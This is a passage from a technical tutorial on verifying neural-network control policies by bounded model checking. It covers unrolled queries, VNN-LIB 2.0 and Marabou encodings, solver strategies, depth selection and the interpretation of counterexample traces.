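The engineer can keep the bracket of bad states in a single query or split it into k queries, one for each state. The run contains a bad state exactly if s₁ is bad, or s₂ is bad, and so on, so the whole search is SAT if any of the k queries is SAT, and UNSAT if all of them are UNSAT. Zangooei and colleagues use the same reasoning to split comparisons between two copies of a policy. One of their properties for the video streamer Pensieve requires that a small change in the input move the chosen bitrate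 by at most two levels. With six bitrates, 12 ordered pairs of choices break this rule, and each pair becomes its own query.

The separate query for step i needs only the first i copies of the network. At depth 10, the ten separate queries contain 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies in total, compared with 10 in the single query. But the small queries come first, and if one of them is SAT, the larger ones are unnecessary. An engineer who raises k one step at a time already works this way. Once depths 1 and 2 are UNSAT, the query for depth 3 can drop the conditions on s₁ and s₂ and keep only those on s₃. It can also include the constraint that s₁ and s₂ are not bad, which the earlier UNSAT results establish.

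Splitting has two other advantages. First, different solvers can take different queries, and Zangooei and colleagues found that their three solvers had complementary strengths. Second, each split query requires several output conditions to hold together, rather than any one of them. This partly explains their finding that one solver, Alpha-Beta-CROWN, did much better when it used the output conditions to narrow the range of values inside the network.

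The two forms can disagree if a run can get stuck. Suppose the engineer gives the cart no next state once it has hit the wall. The single query is SAT at depth 3 but UNSAT at depth 4, even though the crash is still there, because it now requires a fourth transition and the crashed cart has none. Either a query that contains only the steps up to the bad state or a transition constraint that keeps a crashed cart where it is avoids this.

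Limits on the state variables can hide failures in a similar way. If the engineer declares that d is never negative, no run can contain a crash at any depth.

### How the query grows

The robot's query has 4k + 1 variables (k + 1 positions, plus p, q and a for each decision), 2k ReLUs and 2k linear equations. More generally, Hosseini and colleagues prove that describing step t takes at most t + 1 times as many variables as the system's own constraints contain, so the query grows in proportion to its depth.

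The number of case combinations grows much faster, from 2ⁿ for one decision to 2ᵏⁿ for k decisions, where n is the number of ReLUs per copy.

| Depth k | Variables | ReLUs | Combinations of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 64 |
| 10 | 41 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

The number of combinations is an upper limit, and the links between the copies exclude most of them. Unless the robot starts exactly on the line, one ReLU in each copy is positive and the other is zero, and the robot changes sides at every step. Only two of the 64 combinations at depth 3 describe such a run, one for right-left-right and one for left-right-left. A solver has to derive this restriction itself.

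Real policies are larger. Eliyahu and colleagues list 48 neurons for the congestion controller Aurora and 384 for Pensieve, so ten decisions involve 480 neurons for Aurora and 3,840 for Pensieve. Solvers often add variables of their own. The tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, July 2026) gives a query for a network with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. The query has 12 variables because each ReLU needs one for its input, one for its output and one for the difference between them. Ten unlinked copies of that network would need 120.

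### Passing linked copies to a solver

Many verifiers accept only one network per query. whiRL therefore merges the k copies into one network that is k times as wide. Its input layer holds the inputs of all k steps side by side. No connection runs from one copy to another, so the merged network on its own computes k unrelated decisions. If W is a layer's weight matrix, the merged layer's matrix has k copies of W along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

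The input condition P contains the initial condition and all the transitions, which link the copies of the network. The output condition Q contains the bad states. P also has to include the outputs, because the second state depends on the first action. According to Eliyahu and colleagues, Marabou and many other verifiers allow this. But a verifier that accepts only fixed ranges for the inputs can't handle such a query.

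For such a verifier, an engineer can sometimes chain the copies in depth instead. Since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) equals s, the robot's next position is

s′ = −1.5·ReLU(s) + 1.5·ReLU(−s)

which is itself a small network. Three of these in a row form one deeper network with s₀ as its only input and s₃ as its output. The query then needs only the range of s₀ and the condition |s₃| ≥ 3. This works if the next state is a piecewise-linear function of the current state and action. Where the environment has a choice, the chained network needs an extra input at each step to represent it.

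CAISAR, a platform that sends queries to several verifiers, automates some of this editing. Version 2.0 can combine several networks into one file and build parts of the specification into the new network, if the specification follows certain patterns.

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard format for these queries, made such workarounds necessary. VNN-LIB files state the conditions, and separate ONNX files hold the networks. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain that version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so users merged their networks beforehand. They object that merging prevents the solver from sharing information between the copies, and that the file it checks is no longer the one that runs in the deployed system.

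Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced on 14 December 2025, accepts several networks directly. The keyword "equal-to" marks one network as a copy of another. After a line with the version number, the robot's query for k = 3 would read:

```
(declare-network step0
  (declare-input s0 real [1])
  (declare-output a0 real [1]))
(declare-network step1 (equal-to step0)
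  (declare-input s1 real [1])
  (declare-output a1 real [1]))
(declare-network step2 (equal-to step0)
  (declare-input s2 real [1])
  (declare-output a2 real [1]))

(assert (and (>= s0[0] -1.0) (<= s0[0] 1.0)))
(assert (== s1[0] (+ s0[0] a0[0])))
(assert (== s2[0] (+ s1[0] a1[0])))
(assert (or (<= s1[0] -3.0) (>= s1[0] 3.0)
            (<= s2[0] -3.0) (>= s2[0] 3.0)
            (<= (+ s2[0] a2[0]) -3.0)
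            (>= (+ s2[0] a2[0]) 3.0)))
```

Both later copies refer to step0 because the standard doesn't allow a copy of a copy. The word "real" lets the solver treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the deployed network rounds its numbers.

The file has no variable for the final position, s₃, because every variable in VNN-LIB 2.0 belongs to a declared network and s₃ is not the input of any copy. The last two conditions therefore use s₂ + a₂ instead. If the final state is too complicated to replace in this way, the engineer can declare one more copy with that state as its input. The whiRL numbering doesn't need this adjustment because every state is the input of some copy. The file also has no natural place for a variable that the network doesn't observe, such as the wetness of the cart's track.

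Roy and colleagues expect large efficiency gains when a solver can use the fact that two networks are identical to transfer bounds between them. The gain may be smaller in an unrolled run, because the copies receive inputs from different ranges and the solver can reuse only facts that hold over both. For example, q₀ is never above 1 in the first copy of the robot's network, but q₁ can reach 1.5 in the second.

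A solver can conform to version 2.0 and still accept only single networks, as long as it reports this limit. The VNN-LIB Solver Database collects these reports by running a "supports" command on each registered solver, so an engineer can look up a tool before writing a query for it. The field's annual competition also relies on the format. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which all tools read ONNX and VNN-LIB files and run on the same hardware.

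With Marabou, an engineer can avoid the file format by using the Python interface to start from an empty query and add variables, bounds, linear equations and ReLUs one by one. Such a query can contain several networks, so linked copies don't need to be merged, whereas Isac's command-line demonstration takes one network file and one property file. Isac calls the interface's online documentation outdated, but it lists functions for everything the robot needs, including a constraint for a choice between alternatives.

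In this form, the robot's query for k = 3 would have the 13 variables from before plus one in each copy for −s, for a total of 16. The extra variables are needed because Marabou applies a ReLU to a variable, not to an expression. Nine equations define the negated positions, the actions and the transitions. The rest of the query consists of six ReLU constraints, the two bounds on s₀ and one choice among the six bad conditions.

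## Solving the query and choosing the depth

A complete solver always answers SAT or UNSAT correctly if it has enough time. For ReLU networks, such solvers rely on linear constraints being easy to solve. Each ReLU is in either an active phase, where it passes its input on, or an inactive phase, where it outputs zero. Fixing every ReLU's phase turns each one into a linear equation with an inequality, and once the solver has also picked one of the bad conditions, linear programming can decide the rest. The hard part is the number of possible phase patterns. The line-following robot's query for k = 3 has 64, and a good solver avoids trying most of them.

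### Bounds, relaxation and splits

Solvers start with bounds because they take little compute. If the bounds stay within the limit, the query is UNSAT; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. For the robot, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3.5 cm on the distance from the line after one decision, but the true maximum is 1.5 cm. Since the robot loses the line at 3 cm, these bounds raise a false alarm at the first step.

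The linear relaxation, which lets the 0-or-1 switches take fractional values, is more precise because it keeps part of the connection between the variables. For p₀ it leaves a triangle around the true function, with (s₀ + 1)/2 as the upper edge, and it treats q₀ in the same way. The largest s₁ then comes from the smallest p₀ and the largest q₀. For s₀ ≤ 0 this gives

s₁ = s₀ + 2.5 · (1 − s₀)/2 = 1.25 − 0.25s₀

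which peaks at 1.5 when s₀ = −1. For s₀ ≥ 0 the result never exceeds 1.25. The relaxation therefore finds the exact range, and the query for k = 1 is UNSAT without any case distinction.

At the second step, the result depends on the bounds the solver already has. If it uses the range −1.5 to 1.5 for s₁, the relaxation limits s₂ to 2.25, which is again exact. If it uses the interval range of −3.5 to 3.5, the triangles are larger and the relaxation allows s₂ to reach 4.75, so the solver has to split a ReLU into its two phases. If p₁ is active, s₁ is at least 0, so q₁ must be 0 and s₂ = −1.5s₁ lies between −2.25 and 0. If p₁ is inactive, s₂ lies between 0 and 2.25 by symmetry. One split therefore settles both ReLUs of the second copy and shows that s₂ cannot reach 3 cm.

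For k = 3, a single split on p₀ is enough. If s₀ ≥ 0, the robot is on the left after one decision and on the right after two. This fixes all six phases, and linear programming then finds a violation. The other half of the split fixes each phase the opposite way, so these two patterns cover every run.

Splitting the last copy first works less well. If the solver assumes that s₂ ≥ 0, the relaxation still allows the robot to start at −0.1 and be at −0.975 after one decision, although it would really be at 0.15. This leaves open which side the robot started on, so the solver has to split again.

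*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) describes several rules for choosing which ReLU to split next. One uses polarity, defined as (a + b)/(b − a) for a ReLU whose input ranges from a to b. It prefers values near 0, because a range balanced around zero splits into two halves of similar size. All six of the robot's ReLUs have a polarity of 0, so this rule can't distinguish the best first split from a poor one. Other rules use an estimate of how much a split would tighten the bounds, or a record of how much earlier splits on the same ReLU helped.

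### What the number of patterns says about cost

With n ReLUs in each of the k network copies, the search has to check 2^(k·n) phase patterns in the worst case, but this is not a proven lower bound on the running time. The robot's query, for example, needed one split.

We can expect some queries to be hard because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, a basic problem about true-or-false formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so it can no longer support arguments that verification time must grow exponentially. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model and formalized in the proof language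 Lean 4.

Neither result has been shown to speed up network verifiers. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Raising the depth

Since small queries are usually cheaper and a short counterexample is easier to read, engineers start with a small k and raise it:

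1. Set a time limit and a memory limit, and start with k = 1.
2. If the answer is SAT, stop and examine the trace.
3. If it is UNSAT, record k as completed, add one more copy of the network and solve again.
4. If the solver reaches a limit, stop and report the last completed depth.

If the solver times out at depth 8, it has not determined whether a violation exists at that depth. The result is "no violation up to depth 7", even if the solver spent most of its time on the eighth step.

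In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann ran this procedure with the general-purpose SMT solver Z3 as a baseline for their own method. Their policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each and controlled small planning tasks, such as steering a car around a track or rearranging blocks. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

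| Task | Shortest violation found | Last depth completed with 16 / 32 / 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 3 steps | 12 / 11 / 7 |
| Six blocks | none | 6 / 5 / 4 |
| Eight blocks | none | 5 / 5 / 4 |
| Sliding puzzle, policy ignores move costs | 2 steps (16 units only) | 7 / 3 / 0 |
| Sliding puzzle, policy considers move costs | none | 3 / 3 / 0 |
| Transport | 1 step (16 and 32 units) | 2 / 1 / 0 |

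The racetrack rows continue past the violation because the search was left running to see how deep it would get. The three-step crash took 37 seconds to find with the smallest network and 317 seconds with the largest. In the transport task, where a truck must not be overloaded on a bridge, a one-step violation took 57 seconds to find with 16 units per layer and more than five and a half hours with 32. A depth of 0 means Z3 could not complete one step in 12 hours.

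Vinzent and colleagues conclude that bounded model checking is good at finding short unsafe paths but otherwise useless. This is too harsh a judgement on the method, because their baseline used Z3, a general solver. Their own method, which examines one decision at a time, could handle larger problems mainly because they replaced Z3 with Marabou for every query about the network. They did not report results for the baseline with the same change.

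Their approach to whole numbers would also suit the cart, whose distance and speed are whole numbers. Marabou works with real numbers, so it might return a speed of 3.5. The procedure then solves two new queries, one with v ≤ 3 and one with v ≥ 4, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or rules out every branch. If the first query is UNSAT over the real numbers, it is also UNSAT over the whole numbers.

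A system's behaviour sometimes limits how deep the search needs to go. A cart that starts at most 8 metres from the wall moves at least 1 metre per step until it stops, and it never speeds up. After nine decisions it has either stopped or hit the wall, so there is no reason to go beyond k = 9. The robot has no such limit, and neither do most real agents. For them, an engineer can choose k by estimating how long a failure takes to develop and dividing by the time between decisions. To prove such a system safe at every depth, the engineer needs another argument, such as an inductive invariant.

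### Hiding the intermediate steps

The early cart-pole work shows how much the form of a query can matter. Scheibler and colleagues first translated the network and the physics into basic constraints for the solver iSAT3. The pole simulator used a loop of ten small calculations per decision. iSAT3 had no loops, so they had to write out all ten, which produced over 400 constraints. On a simple property, this plain encoding took 2 seconds at depth 1, 95 at depth 2 and 660 at depth 3, and exceeded the 900-second limit at depth 4. On a more complex property, it completed only two steps.

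iSAT3 narrows the range of one variable at a time, and each change can trigger further changes. With hundreds of linked constraints, it often updated a variable, then one of the variable's inputs, and then had to update the first variable again. It also discarded very small improvements to avoid endless updates, which left the ranges wider than necessary.

Special deduction routines were therefore added to compute the network's output and the pole's next state directly. This left the solver with only five quantities per step: the network's four inputs and the force it outputs. At depth 3, the number of internal variables fell from 187,804 to 361, and the time fell from 660 seconds to 0.4. On the simple property, the new version reached depth 500 in 75 seconds. Each step represents 20 milliseconds, so the check covered ten seconds of motion instead of 60 milliseconds.

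Reaching depth 500 on the simple property is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the solver can go as deep on harder ones. The simple property asks which states are reachable from a range of starting states, so the solver mostly propagates ranges forward. The complex property requires it to work backwards from a set of target states, and the published results for it stop at depth 10. Rounding also widens the ranges at every step, and depth 500 required numbers with 1,024 bits of precision instead of the usual double precision. iSAT3 is also incomplete for the functions involved, so it can end with a small region that may or may not contain a solution.

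The same idea works for the robot. If the engineer combines the correction and the movement into s′ = −1.5·ReLU(s) + 1.5·ReLU(−s), interval arithmetic gives exact bounds of 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 cm for the first three steps, so the false alarm disappears without any split.

### Carrying bounds through the run

Hosseini and colleagues use bounds as a first stage for checking longer runs. Their procedure computes a range for every variable at the first step, uses these ranges as input for the second, and so on. If the ranges prove the property, the check is finished. Otherwise, the solver uses them to fix as many ReLU phases as possible before starting an exact mixed-integer program. The researchers call this adaptive splitting, although it helps by leaving the solver fewer ReLUs to split.

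Their small example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output that feeds back into the next step:

z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z)

With z = 0 at the start, the computed upper bound on z is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, although the true value is always 0. The bounds therefore prove that z ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three. However, they also show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second inner ReLU is always active and only the first needs a case split. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the inner difference is −2x₁, and otherwise it is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither is positive, so z stays at 0.

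One experiment measured the effect on Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags in unpredictable wind. The policy was a recurrent network with two layers of 32 units, and the property limited the craft's tilt at a given step to 6, 9 or 18 degrees. The table gives the range of solving times, in seconds, across the three limits. RNSVerify is an older tool that first converts the recurrent network into a larger network without memory.

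| Step | RNSVerify | Mixed-integer programming alone | With bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | up to 0.1 |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

At step 10, the bounds make the solver about 3.5 to 4 times as fast. The paper reports a roughly tenfold speed-up over mixed-integer programming alone at larger steps, but its figures show a speed-up that large only in the first three steps, where bounds alone settled some queries. The speed-up over RNSVerify is much larger, at more than 140 times at step 5.

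Starting at a small depth adds little time. For the 6-degree limit, all ten queries together took 1,082 seconds, of which the last one took 396. An engineer who skipped straight to step 10 would save about eleven minutes but learn nothing about the earlier steps. Solving time still rises quickly with depth, and in a further test with two or four agents moving towards landmarks, it grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

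### Reusing work and dividing it

When an agent receives a sliding window of measurements, the equalities between overlapping windows let the solver apply a bound from one copy of the network to the others. For example, in the version of the cart with two distance readings, fixing the current distance in one window also fixes the previous distance in the next.

Earlier UNSAT answers can also tighten bounds. In the robot's query for k = 3, they limit s₂ to within 3 cm of the line, whereas simple interval arithmetic gives a bound of 12.25 cm.

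Reusing the solver's intermediate findings requires more care. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to record conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU phases that the solver has found to be impossible. Marabou can reuse these conflicts in a later query if that query concerns the same network and allows no inputs or outputs that the earlier query excluded.

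A deeper query doesn't meet this condition, because it adds a copy of the network and has a different bad state. For the robot, the solver may learn two conflicts at depth 2, that p₁ can't be active and that it can't be inactive, since neither phase leads to a violation at s₂. If it kept both conflicts at depth 3, they would exclude every run, and the solver would return UNSAT although the robot loses the line. Conflicts that follow only from the initial states and the transitions would remain valid, but the solver would have to track them separately from those that depend on the bad state.

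Conflict reuse suits a query whose depth stays fixed while the solver divides the range of initial states. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this kind of division on 491 queries about a controller for spacecraft docking. Each query had 5 seconds at first. If time ran out, the procedure halved the widest input range and gave each half 1.5 times as long. Letting the halves inherit conflicts reduced the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. The reduction was proportionally smaller, from 316 to 234 seconds, in a test of how much an image can change before a network's classification changes. None of their tests increased the number of steps in a run.

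The parts of a divided query are independent, so several processors can work on them at once, as in Marabou's split-and-conquer mode. For the robot, dividing the starting range at 0 fixes every phase in both halves, so this split works as well as the best ReLU split. Dividing ranges is less promising if the environment makes a choice at every step, because each choice adds another range to divide.

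### Choosing a solver

Commonly used solvers include SMT-based tools such as Marabou, mixed-integer solvers such as Gurobi, and bound-propagation tools such as Alpha-Beta-CROWN. Bound-propagation tools compute bounds through the network layer by layer and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

Zangooei and colleagues compared Gurobi, Marabou and Alpha-Beta-CROWN on CMARS, an agent that allocates radio capacity in mobile networks, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. For policies with two hidden layers of 32 units, only Gurobi solved every query. With three hidden layers, Gurobi timed out on some queries, and the best choice depended on the policy. Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi for the version with 15 possible actions, while Alpha-Beta-CROWN solved every query for the version with 30.

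Results also varied by solver for other agents. Marabou could not process the video streamer Pensieve because of how Pensieve's network splits its inputs. For the larger of two Pensieve policies, about 60% of the answered queries were answered by only one of the two remaining solvers. For the congestion controller Aurora, all three solvers proved the properties over 70% of each input's range, but over the full range only Gurobi finished, and it found violations.

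These queries compare two copies of the policy on similar inputs, not on consecutive states, so the results are only a rough guide to unrolled runs. Gurobi first timed out on CMARS at 192 ReLUs, from two copies of a 96-ReLU policy. Unrolling the 48-neuron Aurora network used with whiRL for four decisions gives the same number. The links between steps could make the unrolled query easier or harder.

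For a small policy and a short run, a mixed-integer solver is a sensible first choice, and it also accepts linear transition constraints directly. Marabou is a good second choice because it handles ReLUs and disjunctions without 0-or-1 variables. Bound propagation suits runs that the engineer can write as one deep network. When a query times out, switching to another type of solver may help more than allowing extra time.

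A smaller policy can also help. Reducing Pensieve's layer width from 128 to 64 barely changed its training rewards and cut the number of unanswered queries by about 45%. Removing a ReLU from the policy removes it from all k copies in an unrolled query.

Recent improvements to solvers are promising, but researchers have tested few of them on unrolled queries. Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses Marabou's next split. The agent first imitated existing rules and then learned from its own attempts. Training took about two hours for each set of queries. On safety properties of ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the agent averaged 693 seconds and had 23 timeouts. The fastest existing rule averaged 771 seconds, and the existing rule with the fewest timeouts had 25. Each of these queries concerns a single decision, whereas in an unrolled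 query the agent would also have to learn which copy of the network to split first.

| Work | Improvement | Tested on several decisions in a row? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2025 | bounds from earlier steps fix ReLU phases | yes, including Lunar Lander up to step 10 |
| Swisa and Katz, 2025 | learned choice of the next split | no, single decisions |
| Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026 | reuse of conflicts between related queries | no, related queries at a fixed size |
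| Zangooei and colleagues, 2026 | output conditions tighten bounds while the solver divides the input range | no, two copies with one decision each |

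## Reading a counterexample trace

When the answer is SAT, the solver returns a value for every variable in the query. For the line-following robot at k = 3, Marabou returns 16 numbers, most of them values inside the network. The engineer has to turn these numbers into a run, then find out whether the real agent can produce that run and, if so, whether it matters.

### From a list of numbers to a verdict

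1. Write out the state and action of each step in order. If training rescaled the inputs, for example to the range 0 to 1, convert them back to ordinary units.
2. Feed each state to the deployed network and compare its action with the one in the trace.
3. Start the simulator in the first state of the trace and replay the run. If the environment can respond in several ways, give the simulator the responses in the trace instead of letting it draw its own.
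4. Find the first step that violates the property.
5. Classify the trace.

For the robot, the trace is the sequence of positions 1, −1.5, 2.25 and −3.375 cm. The deployed network computes the same three corrections as in the trace, and the simulator passes through the same positions, reaching the first bad one, −3.375 cm, after the third decision. If the robot can start 1 cm from the line, the violation is real.

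| Verdict | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Real violation | network and simulator both reproduce the run | the agent |
| Impossible transition | the network agrees, but the environment cannot produce one of the states | the transition constraint |
| Impossible start | the run replays, but the system never starts there | the initial condition |
| Rounding or tie | the violation depends on the last digits or on two equal outputs | the margin in the query, or the tie rule |
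| Wrong property | the run replays, but the behaviour is acceptable | the property |

If the network's action clearly differs from the one in the trace, the query is wrong. For example, it may contain old weights or lack the rescaling.

An encoding can reproduce the network accurately but model the environment poorly. *BernBRS* (2026), which also merges consecutive steps into one network, analysed five falls recorded in a simulator. At 500 sample points per run, the merged network and the step-by-step loop differed by at most two parts in 100 million. However, the method replaces the simulator's motion with a linear approximation. In four of the falls, the approximation stayed very close to the logged states, but in the fifth it differed from them by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the narrower range of start states. Conclusions about the fifth fall are therefore weaker, even though the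 network was encoded just as accurately.

After correcting an impossible start, the engineer should raise the depth again. Suppose the robot always starts within 0.5 cm of the line. The trace from 1 cm then cannot occur, and the query for k = 3 becomes UNSAT. But the distance still grows by half at every step, so from 0.5 cm the robot loses the line after five decisions instead of three.

### A spurious trace

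Suppose the robot gets a gentler controller, with 1.5 in place of 2.5, and an uneven floor pushes it sideways by w centimetres at each step. Its next position is

s′ = s − 1.5s + w = −0.5s + w

Real pushes never exceed 0.5 cm, but the engineer cautiously allows up to 2 cm. At depth 1 the robot can get at most 2.5 cm from the line, so the solver returns UNSAT. At depth 2 it returns the positions 1, −2.5 and 3.25.

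| Decision | s | Correction | Position without a push | Next s in the trace | Push needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2 |

The corrections match the network's outputs, but both pushes are four times the real limit, so the trace is spurious. Comparing each push with the limit is more reliable than replaying the run with random pushes, because a random replay would usually fail to reproduce even a real violation.

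No real run of this robot leaves the range from −1 to 1. If s is in that range, −0.5s is at most 0.5 in size, and a push adds at most another 0.5. When the engineer lowers the push limit in the model to 0.5 cm and reruns the check, the solver returns UNSAT at every depth.

The new limit doesn't have to be exact. Under repeated pushes of 1.5 cm, the robot gets ever closer to 3 cm without reaching it, so any limit up to 1.5 cm gives UNSAT. With a limit of 1.6 cm, a violation appears at depth 4. A mixed-integer solver can also look for the violation that needs the smallest pushes. At depth 2, that violation needs pushes of about 1.83 cm. The real robot's pushes are smaller, so this rules out every two-step violation, including the one in the first trace.

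Forbidding only the returned trace would achieve little, since the solver could return another one that starts at 0.999. Lowering the limit to the largest push in a log would be dangerous if larger pushes can occur, because the next UNSAT result would not cover runs with those pushes.

A spurious trace does not show that the agent is safe, either. With the original gain of 2.5 and pushes of up to 2 cm, the solver can return the trace 1, −3.5 at depth 1. This trace is spurious because it needs a 2 cm push, but the real robot still loses the line at depth 3 without any push.

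Some tools tighten the model automatically. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which unrolls the controller and its environment together and encloses curved dynamics between upper and lower linear bounds. If these bounds are too loose to settle the property, CLIPPER either splits a unit of the network into its cases or divides the range of a state variable and computes tighter bounds for each part. This removes false alarms caused by loose bounds, but CLIPPER still takes the user's dynamics and range of disturbances as given, such as a 2 cm limit on the robot's pushes.

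### Rounding and ties

Solvers often return a point on the edge of the constraints. For the robot with gain 2.5, that point could be a start at 8/9 cm, from which the robot reaches exactly 3 cm after three decisions. Floating-point numbers can't represent 8/9 exactly. The nearest single-precision number is slightly too large, and the nearest double-precision number is slightly too small. Even if all later arithmetic were exact, the robot would lose the line from the single-precision start and just keep it from the double-precision one.

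Later arithmetic isn't exact either, because floating-point results depend on the precision and on the order of the operations (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports counterexamples that gave different outputs on different hardware and so no longer violated the property when the organisers replayed them.

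Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting small violations of the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the constraints changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another returned an accepted counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample doesn't count as evidence against a tool that returned UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the recomputed output is also rounded, so rounding can still decide very close cases.

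An exact check of the inputs in an unrolled run is awkward because every input after the first state has to satisfy an equation such as s₁ = s₀ + a₀, and rounded numbers rarely do so to the last digit. It is better to keep only the first state and the environment's choices from the trace and recompute everything else with the deployed program.

If the violation disappears, the engineer can look for a clearer one by adding a margin to the bad-state condition. For the robot, the condition could require 3.1 cm instead of 3. The query is still SAT because a start at 1 cm leads to 3.375 cm, and rounding error in so short a run could not make up the difference. If the query with the margin is UNSAT, only borderline violations remain at that depth, and the engineer has to decide whether they matter.

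A trace that depends on a tie is real only if the deployed program breaks the tie the same way. The crash is real for the cart with separate outputs for coasting and braking, because that cart coasts when there is a tie.

### Where the run went wrong

The first bad step shows when the property fails, which may be long after the agent's mistake. For example, the cart hits the wall on its third decision, but the mistake was its first decision.

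With a few more queries, an engineer can find the last state from which the agent could still have avoided the failure. The first query keeps the run up to the last decision, then lets the solver replace the network's action with any action that avoids the crash. If the result is UNSAT, the next query frees the last two decisions, and so on. For the cart, freeing the last two gives UNSAT, and freeing all three gives SAT, with braking throughout as one solution. These queries work unmodified only if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise the solver can also choose how the environment responds, for example by giving the cart perfect brakes, and the run might be safe only because of that choice.

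*VESPA* (2026), a method for correcting policies that fail verification, goes back through a run in a similar way. It starts from the part of the reachable set that violates the property and reverses one recorded action at a time to find a set of earlier states in which a correction can still help. The user sets how many steps to go back. Properties about reaching a goal need many more steps than safety properties, because the failure only becomes visible at the end of the run and its cause may lie anywhere before that.

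### How much of the initial set fails

One trace doesn't show whether failures are common. Raising the depth one step at a time gives a shortest violation, and the engineer can then add a constraint that excludes it and ask the solver for a different one. Because the states are real numbers, the constraint has to exclude a whole class of runs, or the solver can return a nearly identical trace. The robot's first trace starts to the right of the line, so adding s₀ ≤ 0 excludes all violations that start on that side. The solver then returns the mirror image, −1, 1.5, −2.25, 3.375. If the engineer also excludes starts on the left, the solver returns UNSAT, so the robot has only these two ways to fail at this depth. For a policy with discrete actions, excluding the trace's sequence of actions also rules out a whole class of runs.

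The next step is to measure each group of failures. The robot loses the line within three decisions if it starts at least 8/9 cm away, so one ninth of the possible starts fail. With a slightly wider sensor, which loses the line at 3.37 cm, only starts beyond 0.9985 cm fail.

| Robot loses the line at | Share of starts that fail | Chance that 100 random tests all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 11% | about 1 in 130,000 |
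| 3.37 cm | 0.15% | 86% |

With the wider sensor, a tester would need about 2,000 random starts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The solver does not depend on random sampling in either case, because it searches the whole range.

For larger systems, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how to put a box around the failing states. The solver minimises and maximises each state variable, requiring the next state to lie in the target set. The box contains every state that reaches the target but may contain others. For the robot, a single box over all three decisions would run from −1 to 1 and give no information, because failures occur at both ends. A separate box for each side gives the exact answer.

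If the environment can vary, some starts fail only under certain disturbances, while others always fail. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) separates these groups by computing an outer estimate of the states that may reach a target and an inner estimate of those that must. If pushes of up to 0.05 cm act on the robot with gain 2.5, about 18% of starts can lose the line within three decisions, and about 4% lose it whatever the pushes are.

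Splitting the range gives the failing share directly. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes a procedure that checks whether a region contains any failures, and then whether it contains any safe points. If it contains both, the procedure splits the region and repeats the checks on each part. On the right-hand side of the robot's line, four halvings show that everything below 0.875 cm is safe and everything above 0.9375 cm fails. The failing share is therefore between 6.25% and 12.5%, and further halvings narrow it towards 11.1%. An exact count is much harder to compute than a single SAT or UNSAT answer, so practical tools usually estimate it.

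In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied such estimates to thousands of agents trained for a grid game and for robot navigation. The inputs that led to unsafe decisions were often concentrated in small regions, where ordinary tests were unlikely to find them. These regions also moved unpredictably during training, so a map of failures for one version of an agent may be wrong for the next.

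Their measurements cover single decisions, so a failing region may include inputs that no run reaches. An unrolled query avoids this by measuring the share of initial states that lead to failure. But this share is the probability of failure only if all initial states are equally likely. For example, the robot never fails within three steps if an operator always places it within 0.8 cm of the line, but it fails every time if a charging dock always releases it at 0.95 cm.

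### Pensieve's low-quality videos

Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check whether Pensieve, which streams video in 4-second pieces, behaves sensibly over whole short videos. The network's inputs are the recent download times and throughputs, the quality of the last piece, the seconds of video in the buffer, the possible sizes of the next piece, and the number of pieces left. The transition constraint shifts the download time and throughput histories, lowers the number of pieces left by one, and requires the last piece's quality and size to match the network's choice.

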